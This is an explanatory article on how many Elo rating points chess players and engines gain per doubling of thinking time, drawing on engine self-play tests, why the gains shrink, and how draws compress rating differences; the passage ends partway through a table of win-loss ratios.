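# Elo gained per doubling of thinking time in chess, and what it says about speed versus skill

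## What does it mean to trade thinking time against skill in chess?

Competitive chess players have limited time to think, and their results determine their Elo rating, which measures how strong they are. We can therefore ask how many rating points a player would gain by thinking twice as long, a question that has no clear equivalent in most other activities. We can then compare that gain with the gain from knowing more or judging positions better, and ask how much extra thinking time would make up for weaker knowledge or judgment.

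In *humans versus computers*, a thread on TalkChess, a forum for people who write and test chess programs, the user ozziejoe asked how much stronger a player with five minutes would have to be to break even over a thousand games against a player with ten. He or she asked the same about one hour against two. ozziejoe had heard that computers gain about 50 rating points per doubling of thinking time, and suspected that humans gain quickly when time is very short and then hardly at all. Answering these questions requires knowing what a rating point is and what a chess clock does and doesn't control.

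### What a rating point is worth

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the rating system for the United States Chess Federation around 1960, and the international federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. It works with expected scores. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the ratings predict. For a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's, the usual formula is

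expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a rating lead of D = 70, 10^(−D/400) is about 0.668, so the expected score is 1/1.668, or about 0.60 (60 game points from 100 games). A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) restates the 400-point result as odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the expected score approaches 1 but never reaches it.

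The 400 in the formula was chosen for convenience. American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and according to the seminar notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), dividing by 400 gives a player with a one-class lead an expected score of roughly 75% (76%, to be exact). A second version of the curve is also in use. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, and the official table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) still has his values. The table agrees with the formula at 70 and 100 points and differs slightly at 400, where it gives 0.92. The difference hardly matters for gains as small as those from doubling thinking time.

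Elo's version still helps with intuition. He made each rating class 200 points wide, or one standard deviation of a single player's performances, so the weakest member of a class on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on an off day. A gain of 70 points is therefore about a third of a player's ordinary variation. It would be hard to notice in one game, but over a hundred games it would raise a score of 50 to about 60.

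A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings from the same pool of players. As Elo put it, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance". The website Lichess uses a different rating system, Glicko-2, which starts every newcomer at 1500, and Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns against comparing its ratings with those of FIDE or rival sites. Even if two pools used the same formula, their ratings wouldn't be comparable, because the players differ.

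The same caution applies to the ratings of chess programs, or engines, because these are based on games between engines, which rarely play rated games against humans. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2025) puts a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200, a world-championship contender at 2800 and the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. The gap of about 750 points between the contender and Stockfish may not accurately measure the difference in their strength.

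The formula also fits the two pools differently. Berg checked it on a database of about 2.1 million games between humans, and on nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, played at 40 moves in 15 minutes. The lower-rated side scored somewhat better than the formula predicts among humans, and somewhat worse among engines. A 200-point gap between two engines therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as a 200-point gap between two people, so Elo gains for engines and humans can be compared only roughly.

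### What the clock controls

A time control sets how much thinking time each player gets. For example, "5+3" means five minutes for the game plus three seconds for every move. To compare time controls, FIDE assumes a game of 60 moves, so 5+3 counts as eight minutes. FIDE (2023) defines blitz as more than 3 and up to 10 minutes per player, and rapid as more than 10 and less than 60. For classical games, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player if either is rated 2400 or higher, and at least 90 or 60 minutes for lower-rated players.

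Just under five doublings of thinking time separate the fastest games that most serious players enter from the slowest. Regan gives 3+2 as the most common form of blitz, which allows five minutes for 60 moves. A standard classical control allows 150 minutes, 30 times as much.

Official ratings don't directly show how much Elo a doubling of thinking time adds. FIDE keeps separate lists for classical, rapid and blitz chess, and each list reflects only how players do against one another. If everyone has less time, everyone may play worse without ratings falling. A player rated 2500 in both classical and blitz therefore doesn't necessarily play equally well at both speeds. A better source would be a large set of games at time odds, in which one player has a stated multiple of the other's time, but FIDE does not rate games with unequal clocks.

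Doubling a person's clock also does not double their thinking, partly because they may not use the extra time. Ovyron, another member of the TalkChess thread, reported spending the same time on moves with 40 minutes on the clock as with 20, so the longer control helped only the opponent. People also think while the opponent's clock is running. In a game of ten minutes against five, both players sit at the board for the same fifteen minutes at most, and the one with less time can use the opponent's long turns to think.

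### How an engine turns time into moves

Thinking time is much easier to define for an engine. From a given position, the engine builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Each position it examines is a node. Each move by one side adds a ply to the depth, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. A tree that ran to the end of every game would be far too large, so the engine stops somewhere and applies its evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position without looking further ahead. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the engine, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

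Suppose the queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A one-ply search scores the capture as winning a pawn. A two-ply search includes the recapture, so it scores the same move as losing a queen for a pawn. The deeper search plays better chess even though both searches may use the same evaluation function, which can be as simple as counting pieces. Extra thinking time repeatedly corrects mistakes of this kind, in positions where the refutation is ten or twenty plies away instead of two.

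How much depth does a doubling buy? According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength*, an article on a reference site for engine programmers, time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes, and that number grows exponentially with depth:

nodes ≈ b^d

Here d is the depth in plies and b is the effective branching factor, roughly the number of moves per position that the engine follows up. Doubling the time doubles the number of nodes searched, which adds log 2 / log b plies. That is one ply if b is 2 and half a ply if b is 4. An engine that followed up all of the thirty or so legal moves in a typical position would gain only a fifth of a ply. In this simple model, going from one second to two adds as much depth as going from one hour to two. An extra minute adds more depth to a short search than to a long one, which is why people who study the subject count in doublings.

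An engine's skill is how well it plays in a fixed amount of time. A program that discards bad moves early has a smaller branching factor b and searches deeper in the same time, and one with a better evaluation function picks better moves at the same depth. Time and skill aren't completely separate. A more knowledgeable evaluation usually takes longer to compute, so the engine searches fewer nodes, a trade-off programmers call search versus knowledge. The Chessprogramming wiki also counts time management, the division of the clock among the moves of a game, as part of playing strength, and that skill consists entirely in using time. The distinction still mostly holds. Making the same code run twice as fast gives an engine the equivalent of twice the time without adding skill, but no one can speed up a grandmaster's thinking while leaving everything else unchanged.

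### Measuring a doubling

In handicap chess, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a knight. Elo concluded that the value of this handicap in rating points could not be worked out from theory. Measuring it would take matches between equally rated players, first on level terms and then with each side giving the odds in turn. He thought a match needed at least 30 games to be statistically reliable. Time odds are a similar handicap, but they are easier to test with engines than with humans, because equally rated humans are only approximately equal in strength, while an engine tester can play a program against itself.

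That is a self-play match. The tester takes two copies of one engine, with the same settings and hardware, and gives one copy twice the time. The copies play a long series of games from varied openings, with each copy taking White equally often. (The colours matter: Berg found that having White is worth about 39 points in engine games, which is not small beside the effect under test.) The tester then runs the Elo formula backwards, with S as the score per game of the copy that has more time:

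D = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

Suppose that copy wins 300 games out of 1,000, draws 600 and loses 100. It scores 600 points, so S is 0.60 and D is about 70, which is the Elo per doubling for that engine at that starting time control. A match with 600 wins, 400 losses and no draws would also give 70, because the formula uses only the score. This becomes a problem once engines draw most of their games.

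Thirty games are far too few to measure the Elo gained from doubling thinking time. Elo's formula for the standard deviation of a match score is the square root of Npq, where N is the number of games and p and q are the two sides' expected scores per game. For 30 games between equals, this gives 2.7 game points, or a little over 60 Elo, which is about as large as the gain being measured. The uncertainty falls to about 11 Elo with a thousand games and to between 3 and 4 with ten thousand, or somewhat less when many games are drawn. Testers therefore prefer many fast games to a few slow ones, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes very short time controls as standard practice. Long thinking times, where the effect of another doubling is of most interest, take the longest to test.

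A self-play match tests a program against a single opponent, a copy with the same blind spots, on unequal clocks. The Chessprogramming wiki recommends measuring strength against a wide range of opponents with equal clocks. A gain of 70 points against the copy may not mean a gain of 70 against other opponents, so the result should be read as a controlled measurement of what time does for one program.

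A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings of thinking time, since ten doublings multiply the time by 1,024. If each doubling added the 50 Elo points that ozziejoe had heard of, the total gain would be 500 points, which gives an expected score of 0.95 against the original player. In engine tests, however, later doublings add fewer points than earlier ones.

### Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence

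The distinction between faster and better thinking also appears in philosophy. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that think far better than people, and its third chapter describes the forms they could take. Two entries on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarize the relevant forms. *speed superintelligence* defines the first as a machine with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works many times faster. *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as a machine that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

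*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the difference between faster and better thinking with two bakers, one who makes the same cake in less time and one who makes a better cake. It notes that multiplying speed by ten has a plain meaning, but it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean. The guide also reports the chapter's comparison of electronic components with neurons, in which the components are ten million times faster. That would be a little over 23 doublings, although the speed of a component is not the speed of a whole mind.

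People cite chess in this debate because ratings measure the effects of extra speed and extra skill on the same scale. If each doubling of thinking time kept adding points, a fast but ordinary player could eventually match a much better one. But if the gains stopped at some point, no amount of speed could make up for some differences in skill.

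## How much rating does an engine gain when its thinking time doubles?

### Belle and the 100-point rule

The computer scientist Ken Thompson investigated this question in the late 1970s with two experiments on Belle, a chess machine he had helped build at Bell Labs. Monty Newborn describes both in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). Thompson first matched Belle against a copy that searched one ply deeper, with twenty games at each depth from three plies to eight. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and about 170 in the second. In the other experiment, versions searching four to nine plies each played twenty games against every other version.

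Thompson varied depth, so his results have to be converted to doublings of time. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings of speed. Newborn had suggested that a doubling adds 100 points, which makes a ply worth about 250. His rule fitted the programs of the day at four to six plies, but at greater depths Belle gained less than it predicted, and Thompson saw the gains shrink above a rating of about 2000. In an oral history recorded in 2005, he still gave 100 points per doubling as the figure for the early 1980s. He added that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but that he couldn't tell where from Belle's place on it.

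Twenty games were too few to show whether the difference between 240 and 170 was real. Even between equal players, the standard deviation of a twenty-game match is nearly 80 Elo, so luck could explain the whole difference. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine ProDeo, later used the same design at much greater search depths. According to *Experiments*, a page on his website rebel13.nl, ProDeo gained 244 Elo from its fifth ply, 134 from its eleventh and 98 from its sixteenth, although the deepest matches had only 200 games each.

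Programmers' rule of thumb has fallen from 100 points per doubling to between 50 and 70. The lower figure is what ozziejoe had heard. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) gives 70 as the usual claim, though Hippke calls it "forum wisdom that is perhaps not the last word" in the comments. If the gain shrinks as thinking time grows, no single number can be right at every speed. To measure how quickly it shrinks, testers need a long chain of matches, each starting at the thinking time where the previous one ended.

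### Eight doublings with Komodo 9.3

*Doubling of time control*, an October 2016 TalkChess thread by Andreas Strangmüller (fastgm), reports the chain of matches that other hobbyists treat as a reference. He ran Komodo 9.3, then one of the strongest engines, on a single core of an Intel i5-750 at 3.5 GHz. Each match had 3,000 games, with two copies of the engine playing 1,500 opening positions once with each colour. Neither copy could think on the opponent's time or use endgame tables, and the software never declared a result early. The shortest time control was 10+0.1, meaning ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

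| Longer clock (seconds) | Shorter clock (seconds) | Average time per move with the longer clock | Extra search depth | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20+0.2 | 10+0.1 | 0.4 s | 1.96 plies | 144 |
| 40+0.4 | 20+0.2 | 0.8 s | 1.98 plies | 133 |
| 80+0.8 | 40+0.4 | 1.6 s | 1.85 plies | 112 |
| 160+1.6 | 80+0.8 | 3.2 s | 1.95 plies | 101 |
| 320+3.2 | 160+1.6 | 6.3 s | 2.01 plies | 93 |
| 640+6.4 | 320+3.2 | 12.6 s | 2.02 plies | 73 |
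| 1280+12.8 | 640+6.4 | 24.8 s | 1.91 plies | 59 |
| 2560+25.6 | 1280+12.8 | 49.8 s | 1.91 plies | 51 |

With 3,000 games, the standard error is about 6 Elo at most. The fall from 144 to 51 is therefore too large to be due to chance, though the difference between the last two results could be. Based on the totals fastgm posted, the eight matches took about 11,400 hours of engine time, or 1.3 years on one core, and half of that went into the last match.

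The search depth column shows that the copy with more time searched about two plies deeper in every match. This agrees with the simple model, in which every doubling adds the same depth. Two plies per doubling corresponds to an effective branching factor of about 1.4, far below the 5.5 assumed for Belle. The eighth doubling added as much depth as the first but only about a third as many rating points.

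Dann Corbit, a reader of the thread, took the falling numbers as evidence of a flaw in the Elo model, because an engine doesn't get weaker when it thinks for longer. Sven Schüle replied that only the differences were getting smaller. The eight gains total 766 points for 256 times the thinking time, an average of 96 per doubling. That average is close to Newborn's old figure, but Komodo gained much more than that at the start and about half as much at the end.

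The longest clock allows about 68 minutes by FIDE's 60-move convention, so the series runs from games of a few seconds to slow tournament chess. With that much time, Kai Laskos, another tester, placed Komodo at about 3260 on the CCRL list, a volunteer-run rating list for engines. Even at that strength, Komodo still gained 51 points from another doubling.

### Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8, counted in nodes

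An engine searches more nodes in the same time on a faster computer. Testers can avoid this problem by giving each copy of the engine a fixed number of nodes per move, which also removes time management from the comparison. Laskos used this method in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* to test Houdini 3, a leading engine of about 2013. He started with 2,000 nodes against 4,000 and went through eleven doublings, with about 5,000 games in each of the first six matches, 2,000 in each of the next three and 1,000 after that. Two later matches extended the series to thirteen doublings.

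Hippke's series covers almost the same range. He wanted to know how a modern engine would perform on old hardware, so he started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million nodes per move and kept halving that number until it reached about 4,300. The table lists his results next to Houdini's at nearly the same node counts.

| Nodes per move, before and after doubling | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | not tested |
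| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 to 16 million | 68 | 14 |

The gains in the Houdini column never increase from one doubling to the next. The first eleven doublings add 1,920 points and all thirteen add 2,066, which is the distance from a beginner to a world champion. The column starts far higher than the Komodo series because the Houdini tests began with far less search. At a few thousand nodes per move, an engine overlooks simple tactics that it can find with twice the time. The thirteenth doubling, which Laskos equates with going from 40 moves in four minutes to 40 in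 eight on CCRL's reference computer, adds close to the traditional 70 points. A curve he fitted to the results gives a gain of about 45 points at 40 moves in two hours, but nobody has played the games needed to check this.

Stockfish 8 also gains most at the bottom and least at the top, but its column is erratic, with a gain of 86 between gains of 277 and 175. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the lower half of the series. Sampling error at that size is roughly 10 to 20 Elo, too little to explain jumps of 100 or more. Very short time limits may be part of the reason. Hippke's first match gave one copy 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other 45. If he kept halving the time, the last match allowed about 0.02 seconds for 40 moves, and small software delays could then matter as much as the search.

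At the other end the problem is the number of games. The gain of 14 points comes from a match of only 100, with a standard error of perhaps 20 Elo or more, so on its own it can't rule out a gain of 40 or 50. The next three results are low as well, and bad luck four times running is less likely. But Schröder's tests on the next version, Stockfish 9, found much larger gains at similar clocks. The page on rebel13.nl gives these results for doubling the time:

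| Starting clock | Games | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| 40 moves in 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 |
| 40 moves in 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 |
| 40 moves in 1 minute | 500 | 83 |
| 40 moves in 2 minutes | 500 | 66 |
| 40 moves in 5 minutes | 200 | 46 |
| 40 moves in 10 minutes | 100 | 52 |
| 40 moves in 20 minutes | 100 | 45 |

Hippke started from 45 seconds, where Stockfish 9 would have gained 83 to 94 points. His computer may have been several times faster than Schröder's, which would make a later row of the table the right comparison, but the gains there are still three times Hippke's 14 points. It seems more likely that his series understates the gain at high node counts than that Stockfish 8 could barely improve with more time.

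### Eleven engines in 2021

Each of these series follows one engine, and the engines differ in strength, age and hardware. In October 2021 Schröder ran the same test on eleven engines. Each engine played itself with one side given twice as much time, averaging one second per move against two, then two against four, four against eight, and eight against sixteen. The results are on rebel13.nl, alongside approximate ratings from GRL, another engine rating list.

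| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s | Sum of the four gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 112 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 154 |
| Dragon 2.0 | 3600 | 68 | 52 | 45 | 29 | 194 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 297 |
| Koivisto 6.0 | 3400 | 80 | 57 | 53 | 47 | 237 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 361 |
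| Counter 3.8 | 3000 | 89 | 103 | 66 | 82 | 340 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 386 |
| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 | 419 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 471 |
| Zevra 2.4 | 2600 | 101 | 95 | 61 | 85 | 342 |

Four doublings of thinking time added 112 Elo points to Stockfish 14 and 471 to Fruit 2.1, an engine from the mid-2000s. The gain per doubling shrank as time grew for most of the engines, but hardly changed for Fruit. The smaller irregularities don't mean much. For example, Stockfish 14's apparent recovery from 15 to 24 points is about the size of the sampling error, because its game totals imply only 250 games for eight seconds against sixteen, compared with 1,000 for one second against two.

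An engine's rating alone doesn't predict its gain. Zevra was the weakest engine in the test and gained less than Fruit at every step. Stockfish 11 was about 100 points stronger than Koivisto and still gained more from every doubling. Schröder was surprised by Stockfish 11 in particular, which gained more than twice as much as Stockfish 14 from the same extra time. Stockfish 11 evaluates positions with rules that programmers wrote by hand, while Stockfish 14 uses a small neural network. He suggests that further progress for the top engines depends increasingly on evaluation, perhaps more than on search.

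### Do top engines still gain anything?

In March 2026 Uri Blass, who has taken part in these discussions for years, wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that a doubling used to be worth about 70 points but that today's top engines earn "almost 0" (Blass, 2026). He gave no data. A member called syzygy objected that if doubling the time made no difference, one could also halve it without loss, then halve it again, and so on. H. G. Muller, who has written several engines, pointed out that there must be an upper limit, since an engine with enough time would solve the game. Both syzygy and Muller can be right, because the gain may be heading towards zero but still be some way above it.

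The best recent figures come from the Stockfish project. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page in its documentation, includes matches in which Stockfish 17 kept a constant clock while the older Stockfish 14 got the same time, four times as much or eight times as much. Each match had 35,840 pairs of games, or about 72,000 games, which leaves very little room for luck. The developers used two sets of openings, one roughly balanced and one in which a side starts with an advantage. Subtracting one result from the next gives the gain to Stockfish 14 from its extra time:

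| Starting clock and openings | Gain per doubling, from 1 to 4 times the time | Gain from the next doubling, 4 to 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1, balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 10+0.1, unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 60+0.6, balanced | 26 | 12 |
| 60+0.6, unbalanced | 38 | 42 |

Blass was nearly right about balanced openings and long clocks. The last doubling, from four minutes plus 2.4 seconds a move to eight minutes plus 4.8, gained Stockfish 14 only 12 Elo points. When the openings gave one side an advantage, the same doubling gained 42. The engine and the clocks were the same in both tests, so the gain with balanced openings is small partly because those games often end in draws. The 42-point gain is close to the gain of up to 46 points that Stockfish 18 made over Stockfish 17, according to its 2026 announcement.

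The same documentation shows how the gain has changed between versions. In a tournament at 5+0.05 on unbalanced openings, each release played both with the normal clock and with time odds of 20%, which is between a quarter and a third of a doubling. The odds were worth 38 to 41 points to Stockfish 7 through 11, and about 25 to Stockfish 15. In an older self-play test of 1,000 games, one copy played at 60+0.6 and the other had eight times as long. The extra time was worth 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Stockfish 14 gained about 64 points in total from the same eightfold increase on balanced openings. The comparison is rough because the Stockfish 14 figure comes from games against a different version.

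Stockfish 14 dates from 2021, and none of these matches measures how much Stockfish 18 gains when its thinking time doubles. The trend across versions suggests that it gains less than its predecessors, so "almost 0" may fairly describe ordinary games between today's best engines at slow time controls.

### A neural network with a tree search

All the engines so far search in broadly the same way, examining as many positions as they can and scoring each one quickly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, examined far fewer positions and used a large neural network to evaluate them and suggest promising moves. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small system of this type from scratch through self-play in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. To measure its strength, Braun played it against Stockfish 13, which had a fixed number of nodes per move.

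Without any search, the system played the move its network ranked highest and had a rating of 1,658. A search here is one path through the tree of moves, usually ending in one network evaluation. With 100 searches per move, the rating was 2,456. It rose to 2,925 with 1,000 searches, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Braun estimates that 100,000 searches would take under five seconds of thinking time. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the three tenfold increases from 100 to 100,000 searches were worth 141, 57 and 41 points per doubling.

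The last increase added 137 points in total, but that number is uncertain. Each rating comes from 100 games, and combining the errors of the last two ratings gives a 95% range of roughly 70 to 200 points for the difference. Braun also tested each setting against a second, easier Stockfish opponent, and the last gain was 179 points in those matches. The ratings depend on an older calibration of Stockfish's strength at each node limit, which he read off a published graph. The system also searched 16 paths at once at the highest setting, compared with 4 at the one below. This makes the search faster but can make it slightly worse, because each path has to start before the results of the others are known.

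Even so, the gains follow roughly the same pattern as in conventional engines, very large when there is little search and much smaller later. Braun's opponent was always Stockfish, so this decline can't be caused by matching copies of one program against each other. A much smaller network that he distilled from the first gained 176 points from the same last tenfold increase, which fits the tendency of weaker engines to gain more.

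### Why self-play may overstate the gain

Doubling an engine's thinking time should raise its score less against other engines than against a copy of itself. Two copies have the same evaluation function and the same rules for discarding moves, so the copy with more time normally finds everything the other finds and then searches deeper. The mistakes of the copy with less time are therefore often ones that extra depth exposes. The copies also share their misjudgments. If the engine overrates a certain pawn structure, neither copy can exploit the other's error, and it has little effect on the result. A different engine may well exploit it, however long the first engine thinks, so games against other engines depend partly on differences that time doesn't change.

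It is plausible that an engine gains more per doubling when it plays itself than when it plays a different engine, but there is little direct evidence. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos tested Komodo 5 against Houdini 3. Houdini had one second per move, while Komodo had half a second, one, two or four, with at least 2,000 games at each setting. Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 points from its three doublings. Komodo 9.3, playing itself at slightly faster speeds, gained 133, 112 and 101. After adjusting for the difference in speed, the gains in self-play are about 15 to 20 points higher, even though Komodo 5 was weaker than Houdini 3, which should have increased its gains according to Schröder's results. The two tests used different versions of Komodo, and probably different computers, so they give only a rough indication of the size of the effect.

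Stockfish 14 has been tested both against a different version and against itself. Quadrupling its time from 60+0.6, or about 1.6 seconds per move, added 52 points against Stockfish 17 on balanced openings. In Schröder's self-play matches, going from two seconds per move to eight added 50. These results show no sign that self-play exaggerates the gain. However, Stockfish 17 is a direct descendant of Stockfish 14 and may have inherited many of its blind spots, in which case extra time would help almost as much against it as against a copy.

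Blass raised a separate doubt about adding up the steps. In the thread on Houdini, he guessed that a copy with four times the nodes would beat the original by less than two successive doublings imply, in which case totals such as Houdini's 2,066 points would be too high. Laskos expected the opposite if anything, and thought the difference would be small. Schröder's matches at larger time odds allow a check, and they don't settle it:

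| Engine and time odds | Sum of the separate doublings | Direct match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9, 8 times the time, from 40 moves in 15 seconds | 286 | 253 |
| Stockfish 14, 16 times the time, from 1 second per move | 112 | 121 |
| Dragon 2.5, 16 times the time, from 1 second per move | 154 | 185 |

The disagreements go both ways and range from a tenth to a fifth of the total. Errors of that size would change the height of the curves but not their direction. They also show that the second digit of these figures is not very reliable. According to the Stockfish team's FAQ, accurate comparisons between top engines typically take tens of thousands of games, and of the matches described here, only the team's own come near that number.

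### Where the curves agree and where they part

No doubling of time made an engine weaker in these tests, and in every long series the first doublings gained several times as much Elo as the last. This held whether thinking was limited by the clock or by node count, for both conventional engines and Braun's neural network, and also when the opponent was not a copy of the engine. Adam Hair argues in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the decline is much smaller once draws are left out. That would change how the later gains are interpreted, but not the scores.

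The engines differ in how much time they need before a doubling gains them less than the old figure of 70 points. Komodo 9.3 still gained more than that when going from 6 to 12 seconds per move, but less at the next doubling. Stockfish 9 fell below 70 at 3 seconds, and Stockfish 11, on Schröder's computers, at 8. Stockfish 14 was already below 70 at one second, and its self-play gains had probably fallen below 70 at speeds that nobody would use for a serious game. Fruit never fell below 70, and gained 112 points from its last doubling, from 8 seconds per move to 16.

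## Why does each doubling of time add less?

Komodo 9.3 gained 144 Elo points from its first doubling of time and 51 from its eighth. Such declines have two common explanations. One is that extra search helps an engine less when it already plays well. The other is that the Elo scale makes any advantage look small once most games end in draws. If draws cause the decline, it should mostly disappear when we leave them out, and several testers have published enough detail to check this.

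### Depth grows with the logarithm of time

Solving nodes ≈ b^d for the depth, where b is again the effective branching factor, gives

depth = log(nodes) / log(b)

Suppose b is 2 and the engine examines a million nodes per move. Since log(1,000,000) / log(2) is 19.9, it searches about twenty plies deep. Two million nodes take it to 20.9 plies and four million to 21.9, so each new ply requires searching as many additional nodes as all the previous plies combined.

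But a doubling adds the same depth at any speed, so the formula doesn't explain why later doublings gain less. If each ply added a fixed number of Elo points, each doubling would too. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, a page about a contest for game-playing programs, gives this as a reason to expect each doubling to add the same amount of strength, and notes that experiments on other games have had mixed results.

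Christopher Whittington made a related argument in the 2026 thread started by Blass. He argued that as a search gets deeper, the engine has fewer chances per second to change its chosen move, so the possible gain must fall towards zero. That is right for each extra second. But if every doubling adds the same number of plies, a late doubling gives the engine about as many chances to change its move as an early one.

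In fastgm's matches, the Komodo copy with more time always searched about two plies deeper, but each extra ply added less Elo. The gain fell from an average of 73 points per ply in the first match to 46 in the fifth and 27 in the last, when Komodo was searching about 30 plies deep.

The formula also helps explain why a doubling remained valuable as engines improved. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread by Laskos, a member discussing tests of Houdini was stunned that a doubling still added 70 points or more, as it had twenty years earlier, when engines were about 1,000 points weaker. Schröder replied that branching factors had fallen from 3 or 4 to between 1.5 and 2. By the formula, a doubling used to add about half a ply and now adds between 1 and 1.7, which helped make up for the smaller gain from each ply.

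### Why an extra ply is worth less

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and often several moves preserve that result. A deeper search helps most when a shallower one would have chosen a move that gives up a win or a draw. The stronger the engine, the less often this happens. Otherwise, an extra ply either confirms the move or replaces it with one that is no better.

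Researchers have counted how often an extra ply changes the chosen move. In the 1980s Newborn did this for Belle, which changed its move in about a third of positions at four plies and in fewer than a fifth at eleven. In *Crafty Goes Deep* (1997), Robert Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty to fourteen plies, where it still changed its move in roughly one position in six. So the rate of changes falls with depth, but slowly. The changes probably also matter less, although counting changed moves doesn't measure this.

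Diogo Ferreira's *The Impact of the Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013) appears to conflict with this. Ferreira estimated the engine Houdini 1.5a's rating at about 1970 when it searched six plies and about 2890 when it searched twenty, with the estimates rising in a straight line by about 66 points per ply. A straight line can't show a decline in the gain per ply. Its slope is close to Komodo's 73 and 67 points per ply in the first two matches, where the search was 15 to 19 plies deep. Komodo's gain per ply fell most beyond twenty plies, the deepest search Ferreira rated.

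Plies at different depths may not be equivalent, though. Laskos warned in the thread by fastgm that the depth an engine displays is "pretty meaningless", because modern engines search some moves further than the stated depth and cut others short. Their search trees are dense at low depths and sparse at high ones. Komodo's thirtieth ply may therefore involve a less thorough search than its sixteenth, which would also make it add less Elo.

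### How draws shrink a rating difference

Suppose a player wins three games for every one it loses. If 20 games in 100 are draws, it wins 60 and loses 20, which gives a score of 70% and a rating difference of 147 Elo. If 80 are draws, it wins 15 and loses 5, which gives a score of 55% and a difference of 35 Elo. The player still wins three of every four decisive games, but its Elo advantage is less than a quarter as large.

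More generally, if r is the win-loss ratio,

score = ½ + (share of games not drawn) × (r − 1) / (2(r + 1))

For a ratio of 3, the last fraction is ¼. When the Elo difference is small, halving the share of decisive games (games that aren't draws) roughly halves it.

Stronger play produces more draws because both sides make fewer losing mistakes. Suppose an engine plays a copy of itself with twice the copy's thinking time, and always makes a quarter as many losing mistakes. In fast games, the copy might lose 40 games in 100 and the engine 10, with the rest drawn. The engine then scores 65%, a gain of 108 Elo. In much slower games, both might make a tenth as many losing mistakes, so the engine wins 4 games, loses 1 and draws 95. It now gains only 10 Elo, although the extra time still prevents three quarters of the losing mistakes.

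In this example, both explanations are partly right. The extra time wins fewer points because fewer mistakes are left to prevent, but it is just as effective at preventing them as before, which the Elo gain doesn't show.

### Schröder's matches without the draws

The scores and draw rates on rebel13.nl imply a win-loss ratio for each of the eleven engines tested in 2021. Stockfish 14 scored 55.4% with two seconds per move against one, and 84.1% of the games were draws. Each draw counts as half a point, so it won 55.4 − 42.05, or about 13.4%, of the games and lost about 2.6%, which is roughly five wins for every loss. The table gives the same calculation for each engine at the fastest and slowest settings.

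| Engine | Draws, 1 against 2 s | Wins per loss | Draws, 8 against 16 s | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 84% | 5.2 | 89% | 4.4 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 76% | 4.1 | 92% | 11.5 |
| Dragon 2.0 | 73% | 6.6 | 82% | 2.7 |
| Stockfish 11 | 65% | 6.1 | 76% | 4.4 |
| Koivisto 6.0 | 68% | 6.0 | 78% | 4.3 |
| Clover 2.4 | 58% | 7.5 | 69% | 3.8 |
| Counter 3.8 | 63% | 5.5 | 66% | 5.3 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 46% | 4.4 | 53% | 2.5 |
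| ProDeo 3.1 | 45% | 4.9 | 58% | 3.9 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 39% | 3.6 | 44% | 3.5 |
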